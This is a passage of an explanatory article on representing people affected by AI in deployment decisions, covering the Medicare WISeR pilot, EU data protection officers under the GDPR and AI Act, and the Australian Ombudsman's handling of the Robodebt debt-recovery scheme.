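# Representing affected people in decisions to deploy AI

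## What it means to represent affected people in a deployment decision

Representing affected people in AI deployment means giving the people an AI system acts on, or someone who speaks for them, a formal part in deciding whether to deploy it. They usually have none. A benefits agency buys software to flag suspicious claims, or an employer buys a tool to rank applicants, and the claimants and applicants find out later, if at all. Several kinds of office, some much older than AI, exist to provide this representation: ombudspersons, data protection officers, community advisory boards, works councils, company oversight boards and public-interest auditors.

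### A pilot in six American states

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, offers a current example. Doctors treating patients on traditional Medicare have not needed advance approval for most procedures. That changed on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a pilot called WISeR. More than a dozen procedures there now need approval, and private technology companies review the requests, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. According to Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, AI helps judge whether a treatment is clinically appropriate and fits Medicare's coverage rules.

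The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, decides whether to run the pilot and on what terms. Staff at six contractors use the software. The system acts on patients, who may never see it. They experience it as an approval, a refusal or a wait.

The contractors also have money at stake. CMS bases their pay on requests that did not end in a paid claim, so a company can earn a share of what Medicare saves. Officials argue that advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) presents that argument alongside the accounts of doctors and patients, who called the trial "horrendous". Hanson describes two safeguards that CMS built into the pilot. A clinician has to check each refusal, and the contractor earns nothing for a case if the patient appeals and wins. These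 safeguards protect a patient's own claim, but they give patients no say over whether CMS should have started the pilot, how it pays the contractors, or when the pilot should end.

### The terms

An affected person is anyone an AI system acts on or harms, whether or not they use it, such as a Medicare patient, a job applicant, a resident under a police camera or a chatbot user. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into operation and decides how it is used. In WISeR, the deployer is mainly CMS, but contractors run the tools. Splitting these roles makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. A deployment decision is any decision to launch a system for real use, or to change, limit, pause or withdraw it later, so a deployer makes many over a system's life.

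Standing is a recognised right to take part in a deployment decision or to challenge it. This is broader than the legal sense, which is the right to bring a case, but it still means more than permission to comment. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes duties that an agency owes up its own chain of command from rights that a person can invoke. It draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom state AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a person whom an agency fails to notify has nothing to invoke. A Medicare patient has somewhat more standing because they can appeal a refusal, but only in their own case.

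A representative is a person or body with a formal role in the decision whose task is to speak for affected people. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys American and European laws that call for participation and finds that almost none of them define what it means to represent a group. Practice therefore varies. San Francisco's police department picks members of its advisory boards by district, while Phoenix has a separate board for each of twelve demographic groups. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has proposed a method closer to jury selection. Under any of these approaches, people may wrongly assume that one person of a given race or income speaks for everyone who shares it. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest a simple test, which they call the standing gap, that compares the groups a policy document names with the people who sat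 on the body that drafted it.

### Polls, comments, assemblies and lawsuits

Other ways of hearing the public are easy to confuse with representation. A poll measures opinion, but the deployer can ignore the results. Public comment lets anyone write in, but in practice it favours those with the staff and time to write, and commenters take no part in what happens next. In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lot deliberate on a question, usually one of general policy. The assembly then disbands, so it cannot respond when the vendor later updates the system.

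A court can have far more power than any adviser, but lawsuits come late, and a judge decides whether the deployer broke the law, which is a narrower question than whether the deployment was a good idea. WISeR is an example of the delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF published in September, which include evidence of widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. A further batch, public since 27 October, includes letters that CMS sent between January and March, confronting four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. A patients' representative with a right to see the agency's correspondence could have read these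 letters within weeks of the launch.

Elected politicians are representatives too, and in July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But a senator represents everyone in a state on every subject, and Medicare patients waiting for a procedure are a small share of those people.

### Four roles

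An ombudsperson receives complaints, investigates them and recommends remedies, but usually cannot order them. The office depends on people complaining, and those who complain are not a fair sample of the people affected. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by France's data protection authority, which found that people who complained to such authorities were mostly men with good education, income and social position.

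European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises the organisation and monitors what it does with personal data. The DPO works for the organisation and so has a chance to see a project early, which outsiders rarely get, but the law bars the organisation from telling the DPO how to do the job.

A community advisory board is a standing group of residents, service users or their advocates that reviews an organisation's plans. American police forces have had versions since the 1960s, and many more appeared in the 2010s after police violence against Black people. Oakland's commission on surveillance technology is a prominent example. Most boards only advise. Kaminski and Malgieri note that Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, who studied these boards nationally, came to doubt that many of them were useful.

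A public-interest auditor examines the system and owes its duty to the public, not the deployer. Although an auditor doesn't strictly represent anyone, it can prove patterns of errors that affected people can rarely prove from their own cases. A firm that the deployer hires and can replace doesn't fit this definition well, even if it is called a public-interest auditor.

### From being informed to blocking

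Representatives have the least power when they are only informed, meaning the deployer tells them that a system is coming. They have more when they are consulted, meaning the deployer hears their view before it decides but can ignore it. Gaikwad and colleagues place these two levels on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation and note that most participatory AI efforts go no further.

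The next level above consultation is the reasoned reply, in which a deployer that rejects the advice must write down why. This leaves a record that a regulator, a journalist or a court can later compare with what happened. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022 that never became law, would have made companies document which recommendations they had used and why they had left out the others.

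A representative with the power to delay can hold up a deployment for a fixed time or until the deployer meets stated conditions. The deployer still makes the final decision, but delay costs money and disrupts launch dates, which gives the representative bargaining power. The strongest power is to block a deployment. Okidegbe has argued for a community veto over algorithms in policing and criminal justice. Kaminski and Malgieri list a veto among the ways to strengthen the law, but warn that small companies might struggle to comply, unpaid community groups might burn out, and a well-funded group could take control of the veto and use it against weaker ones. They found no law that requires a company or agency to adopt what affected people recommend.

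### Independence, capture and influence

Independence is protection from the deployer's control over appointment, dismissal, pay, agenda and information. Capture happens when a representative comes to serve the organisation it is meant to check. Although the two are related, a board with complete formal independence can still be captured if its members soften because they like the deployer's staff or fear losing access, and an employee on the deployer's payroll may still resist pressure from the deployer.

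Representatives are also meant to guard against regulatory capture. Kaminski and Malgieri draw on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two theorists of regulation who argued in the early 1990s for "tripartism", which brings a third party into the dealings between regulator and company because the two may grow too close if left alone. The third party may grow too close to them as well.

A representative influences a decision when it changes in a way it would not have without them. Influence is hard to prove because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. A deployer may drop a plan after a critical report, but only because the budget ran out. It may also quietly drop a plan beforehand because it expects a critical report, in which case the representative had influence that nobody can see. The best evidence is a dated record of what the deployer intended before the advice and what it did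 afterward, preferably with a stated reason.

Seven questions make roles as different as an ombudsperson and an advisory board comparable:

1. Who appoints the representative? Seattle divides the seven seats on its surveillance working group between the mayor and the city council, and reserves at least five for organisations that serve heavily surveilled communities.
2. Who pays, and is the money enough to hire expertise? Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that explicitly funds affected groups to take part.
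3. Who can dismiss the representative, and on what grounds?
4. What does the representative see: the system, its error rates, the contract, or only a slide deck?
5. When does the deployer bring the representative in, before it buys, before it launches or after complaints?
6. What can the representative stop, and for how long?
7. What changed?

More schemes fail on the fourth question than one might expect, because affected people often cannot find out that a system exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using evidence up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five governments disclosed their own use of AI, and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies.

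### What European law requires

Two European laws come closest to imposing a general duty to hear affected people before deployment. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. An organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must first carry out an impact assessment, a written study of whom the processing may harm and how. Under Article 35(9) it must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of data subjects (the people the data describe) or their representatives. In the sequence above, this counts only as consultation, and a weak form of it. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough, and that regulators do not review every assessment.

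Article 27 of the newer law, the EU's 2024 AI Act, requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before deploying them. The article (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, 2024) covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The deployer must describe, among other things, the categories of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them.

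Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult any of those people, so a benefits agency could complete the whole assessment internally. Consultation appears only in recital 96, under which deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act that guide interpretation but create no duties.

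No deployer has to do even that yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The amended Article 27, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets deployers reuse parts of their GDPR assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire to simplify compliance, but it adds no duty to involve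 anyone.

### Why the duties came out weak

Kaminski and Malgieri explain this softness by who wanted participation and why. One group wanted affected people to have power. It included racial-justice campaigners, scholars who see the harms of data as falling on whole communities, and designers who build systems with their future users. The disability-rights slogan "nothing about us without us" sums up their position. The other group wanted light regulation, in which companies find and manage their own risks, and saw consulting outsiders as a way to spot risks early. Both groups supported "participation", which helped get the word into legislation, but the second group's idea of it shaped the wording: "may involve", "to the extent possible", "where appropriate". Under that wording, participation helps companies manage risks but gives communities no way to refuse a system.

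The drafting history is consistent with this explanation. A December 2023 draft of California's privacy regulations would have required businesses to explain why they had not consulted outsiders on a risk assessment. Under the November 2024 text, a business "may" involve them. The US standards institute NIST likewise softened its voluntary AI risk framework between drafts, replacing "external stakeholder feedback" with feedback from people outside the development team, who could still work for the same organization. Two softened drafts do not prove a motive, and Kaminski and Malgieri allow that the changes may reflect a real concern about compliance costs for small firms. Either way, affected people participate only if the deployer wants them to.

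### Whom developers involve in practice

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommended involving outsiders in order to rebalance decision power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI, asking most questions about one system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

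Only 4% of developers in Kallina and colleagues' study had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. Eleven percent had involved affected people who do not use the system, while 32% reported an effect on such people. So at most one in seven of the developers who reported an effect on the public had involved it, and at most about one in three of those who reported an effect on non-users had involved them. By contrast, 58% had involved typical end-users. The study found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

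Of the 130 respondents, 99 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest came through the researchers' own online networks, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of rates across the industry. Some of the counts are also small (4% of 130 is about five people), so a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. The null result therefore deserves less weight than the raw gap.

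Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, once there was something to show, and none described choosing a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and summed up management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". These findings concern people who build AI systems. An agency or employer that buys a finished product gets involved even later, after the developer has fixed much of the design, and mainly decides whether to use the product, on whom, and with what safeguards.

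## The data protection officer in European law

European law often gives an organisation's data protection officer the right to hear about a decision to deploy AI before it is made, even when the organisation is buying a finished product. More than 700,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer by 2023, according to an estimate by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. The estimate appears in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's data protection regulators coordinate their work.

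### Appointment and protection

Article 37 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires every public authority to appoint an officer, except courts when they are judging cases. A private organisation needs one only if its core activities involve regularly and systematically monitoring people on a large scale, or processing criminal records or sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. A benefits agency must therefore appoint an officer, but a furniture maker that buys a tool to rank job applicants may not need one, since recruitment is not its core activity. National law can extend the requirement, and in 2018 Germany required an officer wherever at least ten people regularly worked on the automated processing of personal data.

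The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For an AI system in use, that is normally the deployer.

Article 38, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 38 GDPR Position of the data protection officer*, requires the deployer to involve its officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue, and to provide resources and access to the data and the processing. The deployer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. People whose data the deployer uses may contact the officer about that use and about their rights, and the deployer must publish the officer's contact details.

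The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, can serve several organisations at once, and can hold a second job in the same organisation if the two roles do not conflict. Article 39 lists the minimum tasks: informing and advising the organisation and its staff, monitoring whether they comply, advising on impact assessments, and cooperating with the regulator and acting as its contact point.

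### One system from proposal to launch

Suppose a city's housing office wants software that predicts which applicants for social housing are most likely to become homeless and ranks the waiting list accordingly. The software would score people automatically and the scores would affect who gets a home, so Article 35 requires an impact assessment before the office uses it. The project team must describe the system and its purpose, justify the processing as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out measures to reduce them.

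During the impact assessment, the office must seek the officer's advice under Article 35(2), as Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer* explains. It must ask the applicants themselves only "where appropriate". Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, and the EDPB later endorsed, suggest questions for the officer, including whether an assessment is necessary, what method to use, which safeguards to apply, and whether the conclusion, including any decision to go ahead, complies with the GDPR. The officer might notice that the vendor trained the model on data about people who had already asked the city for help, so the model could underrate those who never did. The officer might then advise running the software for six months without letting it affect anyone's place on the list.

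If the director wants to launch before the new budget year and refuses the trial, no article of the GDPR requires the director to answer the officer. The 2017 guidelines partly fill this gap by asking the deployer to justify in the assessment why it did not follow the advice. *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (Partene, 2025) points out that the guidelines also call for the officer to have a chance to put a dissenting view to top management and to whoever makes the decision. Together these amount to a reasoned reply, but they rest on guidance rather than the text of the regulation. The GDPR also doesn't require the office to publish the assessment, so an applicant may never learn that the officer objected.

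The office can then launch, because the officer can only advise and monitor. Article 36 does require the deployer to consult the regulator before launching if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. But the housing office rates the remaining risk itself, so a director who accepts a rating of "moderate" can launch without consulting the regulator.

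An officer who thinks the rating is wrong can raise it with the regulator, since Article 39 allows the officer to consult the regulator on any matter where appropriate. This is probably the officer's strongest option, but it is awkward for someone who has to keep working with the same director.

A deployer could give its officer more power. Helbing recommends a binding internal process in which a new or changed use of data takes effect only after a review period ends. This would give the officer a modest power to delay, though the deployer could also withdraw it.

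### How far the officer represents anyone

Housing applicants cannot choose or instruct the officer, or remove one who ignores them. They can contact the officer, but Article 39 does not list handling their complaints among the officer's tasks. Article 38(5) also binds the officer to secrecy, which limits what the officer can tell applicants about a project. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* describes the office as an instrument of self-monitoring, which seems about right.

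Data protection also covers only some of the applicants' interests. Some applicants might object to ranking people by predicted homelessness at all, because families in overcrowded flats would wait longer. That is an argument about housing policy, and the officer has little basis for taking it up if the office uses the data lawfully. An AI system can also affect people whose data it never processes, such as an applicant's children, who have no particular claim on the officer's attention.

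Data protection officers can arguably serve affected people without being chosen by them, as ombudspersons often do for complainants. The GDPR's purpose is to protect individuals, and the EDPB calls officers intermediaries between regulators, individuals and the parts of an organisation. An officer who catches a flawed model before launch has done more for applicants than a representative who learns of it afterwards.

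A representative, as defined here, must have the task of speaking for affected people. The data protection officer's task is to protect their legal rights, and an officer can do everything the GDPR requires without learning what any applicant thinks of the system. The officer is therefore not a representative. The role is closer to that of an internal auditor whose mandate happens to overlap with what affected people need, and its value to them depends on the officer's independence.

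### Two German dismissals

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled on that independence in two cases referred by Germany's Federal Labour Court.

The first concerned a woman, identified in the judgment as LH, who became head of legal affairs at the company Leistritz in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying that it was reorganising and would outsource both functions. German law allowed an employer to end such an officer's contract only for just cause, meaning facts serious enough to justify termination without notice. The lower courts ruled that a reorganisation did not qualify. Leistritz appealed, and the Federal Labour Court asked whether the GDPR permits national protection this strict.

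In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that the GDPR allows Germany's stricter limits on dismissing data protection officers, as long as an employer can still remove an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. The judgment is good for German officers, but the court's reading of the GDPR's own protection may matter more to officers elsewhere. Article 38(3) covers contractors as well as employees, but it prohibits dismissal only on grounds that relate to the officer's tasks. It doesn't govern the employment relationship in general. In a country without a rule like Germany's, an officer who loses the post in a reorganisation shortly after criticising an AI project would need to show that the criticism was the real reason.

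The second case concerned a conflict of interests. FC, an employee of the chip maker X-FAB Dresden, chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and several related companies also made him their data protection officer. At the end of 2017 they removed him from that post at the request of the data protection authority of Thuringia, a German state. X-FAB argued that the two roles were incompatible. FC sued to keep the position and won in the first two courts.

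In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU again accepted the German just-cause rule, but added that national law must not force an organisation to keep an officer who has a conflict of interests. The court held that an officer may have other duties, but none that would lead them to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer has to review these independently. National courts apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works. Applying this test in June 2023, the Federal Labour Court ruled that chairing the works council was typically incompatible with being the data protection officer, so X-FAB had been entitled to remove FC as officer.

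Unusually for a data protection officer, FC had been elected by some of the affected people, though to a different post. The courts had a sound reason for separating the roles, since a works council decides what employee data to request and how to use it. But as a result, the law keeps the independent reviewer separate from the elected representative.

The X-FAB test also makes it hard to strengthen the office by letting the officer approve or block deployments. An officer who could veto the housing software, or approve it on conditions, would arguably be helping to determine how the city processes data and would then have to monitor their own decision. A power to delay fits the test better, because management would still decide. The CJEU has not had to rule on either power.

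### What 25 regulators found in 2023

For the EDPB's investigation, 25 authorities examined the position of officers across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Most used a shared questionnaire, some opened formal investigations, and Poland's regulator relied on inquiries already under way. The authorities contacted 42,875 organisations, of which 15,108 completed the questionnaire, and 19,087 officers, of whom 2,382 completed it.

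The table gives the main results. The figures on instructions and budgets are from Partene's account of the investigation.

| Finding | EU-level figure |
|---|---|
| Officer works full time in the role | 45.82% |
| Several organisations share the officer | 33.97% |
| Officer independently manages the budget allocated to the role | 47% |
| Officer receives instructions about their tasks | 13.82% |
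| Officer takes part in decisions on processing personal data | 17% |
| Officer's tasks include monitoring impact assessments | 69.66% |
| Officer reports to top management once or twice a year | 45.64% |
| Officer suffered dismissal or a penalty for doing the job | 0% to 4.35%, depending on the country |

The figure on impact assessments is the most relevant to AI. Monitoring these assessments was the least common of the tasks that the GDPR assigns to the officer, and in one country only 31.38% of respondents said their officer did it. The median for general advice on data protection was 96.51%. Part of this gap may exist because some organisations have never done an impact assessment and so have nothing to monitor, but the EDPB could not tell from the answers. On average, more than a third of respondents also said that their officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, which leaves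 the officer poorly placed to criticise them.

The regulators found other conflicts. In seven countries more than a fifth of respondents placed their officer in the highest level of management, where people are likely to make the decisions that an officer should review. In four countries at least 30% said nobody expected the officer to report to top management. Up to 15 of the participating authorities saw likely conflicts of interest or risks to independence.

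### How far to trust the figures

Organisations supplied 86% of the completed questionnaires. They were telling a regulator how well they complied with the law it enforces, and Phil Lee, a data protection adviser interviewed by the IAPP, pointed out that they had every reason to present themselves well. This affects the figure for penalties most, because that figure largely reflects what employers said about whether they had punished their own officers, and an officer who had already lost the post was unlikely to be filling in the form.

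Nonresponse is another problem. About 35% of the organisations and only 12% of the officers replied. Nobody knows how the rest would have answered, though an organisation that has neglected the role seems less likely to return a questionnaire about it.

The EDPB's headline percentages are averages or medians of each authority's result, even though one authority handled 10,257 responses and another ten. The 45.82% figure for full-time work is therefore the median national result, although commentators often repeat it as the share of all Europe's data protection officers who work full time. The authorities also contacted different kinds of organisations: the Czech regulator chose ministries, the Danish one municipalities, and the Austrian one financial firms.

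Surveys of data protection officers, like those of employers, may give too favourable a picture. The Dutch regulator surveyed only registered officers, whose organisations had already met one of their obligations by registering them. Its impression was that awareness of the rules was far above average, which it attributed to having asked officers rather than organisations.

A 2024 survey by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection associations, provides a partial check on the EDPB's figures because it asked officers directly. Among those employed in-house, 42% worked exclusively on data protection, close to the EDPB's figure for full-time work, and a third spent less than half their working time on the officer's tasks. Only 24% of officers managed their own budget, about half the EDPB's figure, and nearly half had no budget. The two surveys worded the budget question differently,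 so the gap can't all be attributed to employers' optimism. CEDPO also found that 42% of officers had no supporting staff and that 55% needed more resources.

Both sets of answers predate the main duties of the AI Act, so they work best as a baseline. They describe a role that a large share of organisations treated as part-time even before anyone asked data protection officers to deal with the Act.

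### Enforcement, and the case of Telenor

Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on data protection officers. Ten of the authorities in the EDPB's investigation had enforced these rules before it began. Belgium's authority had issued eight decisions by August 2023, and Poland's had fined an organisation partly for not involving its officer in its processing operations. In some countries, however, regulators cannot fine public authorities, which must always appoint an officer. Public authorities include the agencies that use AI on benefit claimants and residents.

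The Norwegian regulator's case against Telenor ASA, the parent company of a large telecoms group, shows how weak the office can be inside a company. The regulator opened an inspection in 2021 after anonymous tips, according to GRC Report's *Telenor ASA Faces Sanctions for Deficiencies in Data Protection Officer Scheme*. On 10 March 2025, the regulator fined the company 4 million Norwegian kroner (about €350,000).

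According to the lawyer Eva Jarbekk, Telenor's data protection officer was also an associate lawyer in the legal department, with half a post for each role. The job description covered both roles in a single spreadsheet, and the regulator observed that a blank line between them was not enough to separate the duties. Half a post was too little for a company with about 1,500 employees. The officer had no budget, so their line manager approved data protection spending case by case.

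The job description said that the officer reported directly to senior management, but Telenor had no routine for this reporting. The regulator reasoned that an officer in this position has to take the initiative to bypass several managers in order to use a right the law already gives them. Years before the fine, an external officer who held the role for a time had told Telenor that the officer was "unable to perform the role effectively and independently" and had complained of interference in reporting. In a 2021 email exchange, a colleague also warned of a large backlog of impact assessments, and the external officer agreed.

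The regulator did not decide whether an associate lawyer can ever be the officer, or whether an officer may own shares in the company, though it criticised Telenor for never assessing the shareholding. It rejected the argument that the rules mattered less because Telenor had appointed an officer voluntarily. A company that gives somebody the title has to follow Articles 37 to 39.

MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that Telenor abolished the arrangement after the regulator gave it notice. The ruling then ordered Telenor to work out whether the law required it to have an officer at all, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway* (2025). Jarbekk advises companies with no legal duty to appoint an officer to use a different job title if they don't want the obligations. That is sensible legal advice, but it means strict enforcement may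 discourage voluntary appointments, and people affected by those companies' systems would lose whatever protection the office gave them.

Enforcement has continued since, at least on a small scale. Holzhofer (2026), in *3.578 Euro Bußgeld gegen Gerichtsvollzieher*, lists a fine of €3,578 in August 2026 for a bailiff who had acted as their own data protection officer, a clear conflict of interests.

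### Whether officers change AI projects

The EDPB's investigation offers some encouragement. In the press release for its report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the EDPB announced that officers said organisations consulted them in most cases and followed their opinions "quite well". The full report attributes the finding that organisations generally follow the advice to four authorities: those of Ireland, Latvia and Malta and the one that supervises the EU's own institutions. The press release also implies that the people answering the questionnaire were officers, but most were not.

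Even if the answers are accurate, reports that advice was followed may overstate an officer's influence. An organisation might accept a recommendation for a clearer privacy notice but still launch the system on the same day and score the same people. Officers who expect a refusal may also stop recommending larger changes. The questionnaire could not show whether any plan changed after the advice. It had no open questions and none about the kind of processing an organisation carried out, so its results cannot separate AI projects from other processing, such as payroll.

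The court cases and the Telenor decision don't settle the matter either, because they concern the officer's position and not what happened to any particular system. Impact assessments could be better evidence. If deployers followed the 2017 guidelines, each assessment would contain the officer's advice and, if management rejected it, a written reason. A researcher with access to a few hundred assessments could count how often officers proposed limiting or stopping an AI system and check what happened next.

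### New duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment seems a natural task for a data protection officer. Natalija Bitiukova, then IKEA's data protection officer, told the IAPP in early 2024 that officers were good candidates for such duties. She saw strong synergies in some cases and possible conflicts of interest in others, and wanted any new duties to be clearly defined and supported with training and resources.

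Article 27 of the AI Act does not mention the officer, so the deployer decides whether the officer takes part. If the housing office asks its officer to comment on the fundamental-rights assessment, the role stays much as it is under the GDPR, except that the officer considers a wider range of harms. If it asks the officer to write the assessment and choose the safeguards, the officer may determine how the system uses applicants' data, which would raise a conflict of interest under the X-FAB test. The GDPR's ban on instructions and dismissal protects the officer's data protection tasks, but it is much less clear that it would protect an officer who angered management with advice on, say, discrimination under the AI Act.

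The EU's simplification measures have changed the officer's position only indirectly. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets deployers reuse parts of their GDPR assessment in the fundamental-rights assessment, so the officer's advice on those parts can carry over. The European Commission's separate proposal of November 2025 to amend the GDPR included a common EU template for impact assessments but did not change Articles 37 to 39. A template with a compulsory field for the officer's advice and management's reasoned reply would put both into every assessment, with little extra work for the deployer.

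## The Australian ombudsman and the Robodebt scheme

Unlike a data protection officer, an ombudsperson works outside the deployer and usually learns of a system from people it has already harmed. That happened in Australia in late 2016, when welfare recipients began complaining to the Commonwealth Ombudsman about debts they didn't recognise. The office investigated within weeks and got the department to improve its letters and website. But it did not challenge the unlawful calculation behind the debts, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

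### How averaging created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to reclaim welfare payments. Its software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It compared the earnings that people had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the department's benefits service, with the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. If a person didn't supply the fortnightly breakdown, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment.

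In a simplified example, a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (all sums are in Australian dollars). A warehouse worker earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the tax year, $20,800 in total, and claims no benefit. The job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the worker claims the benefit and correctly reports no income. But the employer's tax record shows the job lasting all year, so the software spreads the $20,800 over 26 fortnights.

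| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | none claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $350 |

The 13 supposed overpayments add up to $4,550. If the worker does not respond to the department's letters, a 10% recovery fee brings the bill to $5,005. The worker owes nothing, but may have to find payslips from six years earlier to prove it.

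Real cases were similar. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Ombudsman's report on the scheme, describes a casual security guard whose debt of $3,777 fell to zero once he gave more detail about his earnings. Another claimant had left an employer in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there all year. A debt collector demanded $5,874 from her before the department accepted that she owed nothing. Averaging could also work in a claimant's favour, and the department had never modelled how often it helped or harmed claimants.

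Human Services staff had used averaging since the early 1980s, but the department's guidelines allowed it only after staff had tried every other way of finding the real figures. Staff could demand payroll records from employers, and they investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. Under the automated scheme, the department stopped asking employers for records, left claimants to find the evidence, and expected to make about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17.

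The Department of Human Services sent debt notices under the scheme to 126,571 people in 2016 alone, according to figures it gave the Ombudsman. *'Gross betrayal'* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, put the total number of victims at 433,000. The government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted this verdict in the government's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

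### What an ombudsman can do

People can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman about a federal department without paying or hiring a lawyer. The Ombudsman can also start an "own-motion" investigation without a complaint, which suits a problem that affects many people. Investigators can ask for documents informally or issue a formal notice, which a department has few grounds to refuse. The Ombudsman then reports findings and makes recommendations. If a department ignores them, the Ombudsman can take the matter to the prime minister and Parliament. The Ombudsman cannot cancel a debt, order a department to suspend a system or give a binding ruling on the law.

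One argument for limiting an ombudsman to recommendations is that officials may speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. The limit also leaves the courts to decide what the law means. But an ombudsman who cannot give orders depends on its credibility, and a department can use a favourable or merely vague report to make itself more credible. The office is also impartial and does not act for complainants as a lawyer would, so affected people cannot instruct it on which questions to press.

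### The investigation

Between November 2016 and January 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about debts from the scheme. The count reached 331 by the end of March, according to an answer to a parliamentary question published by the Parliament of Australia. Complaints were few compared with the number of debt notices, but enough for the office to open an own-motion investigation in January. Richard Glenn, acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017, was in charge.

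The investigators had to deal with both Human Services, which ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services had advised that using averaged income to work out someone's entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. That opinion was the most important document in the investigation. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's inquiry into six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, reconstructs from emails and testimony how officials handled the opinion.

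On 16 January 2017 the investigators met Social Services officials to discuss the scope of their work. According to a Human Services official who attended, the investigators planned to focus on how that department had implemented the scheme and were comfortable with the policy. The Royal Commission found that the two senior Social Services officials at the meeting failed to mention the 2014 opinion.

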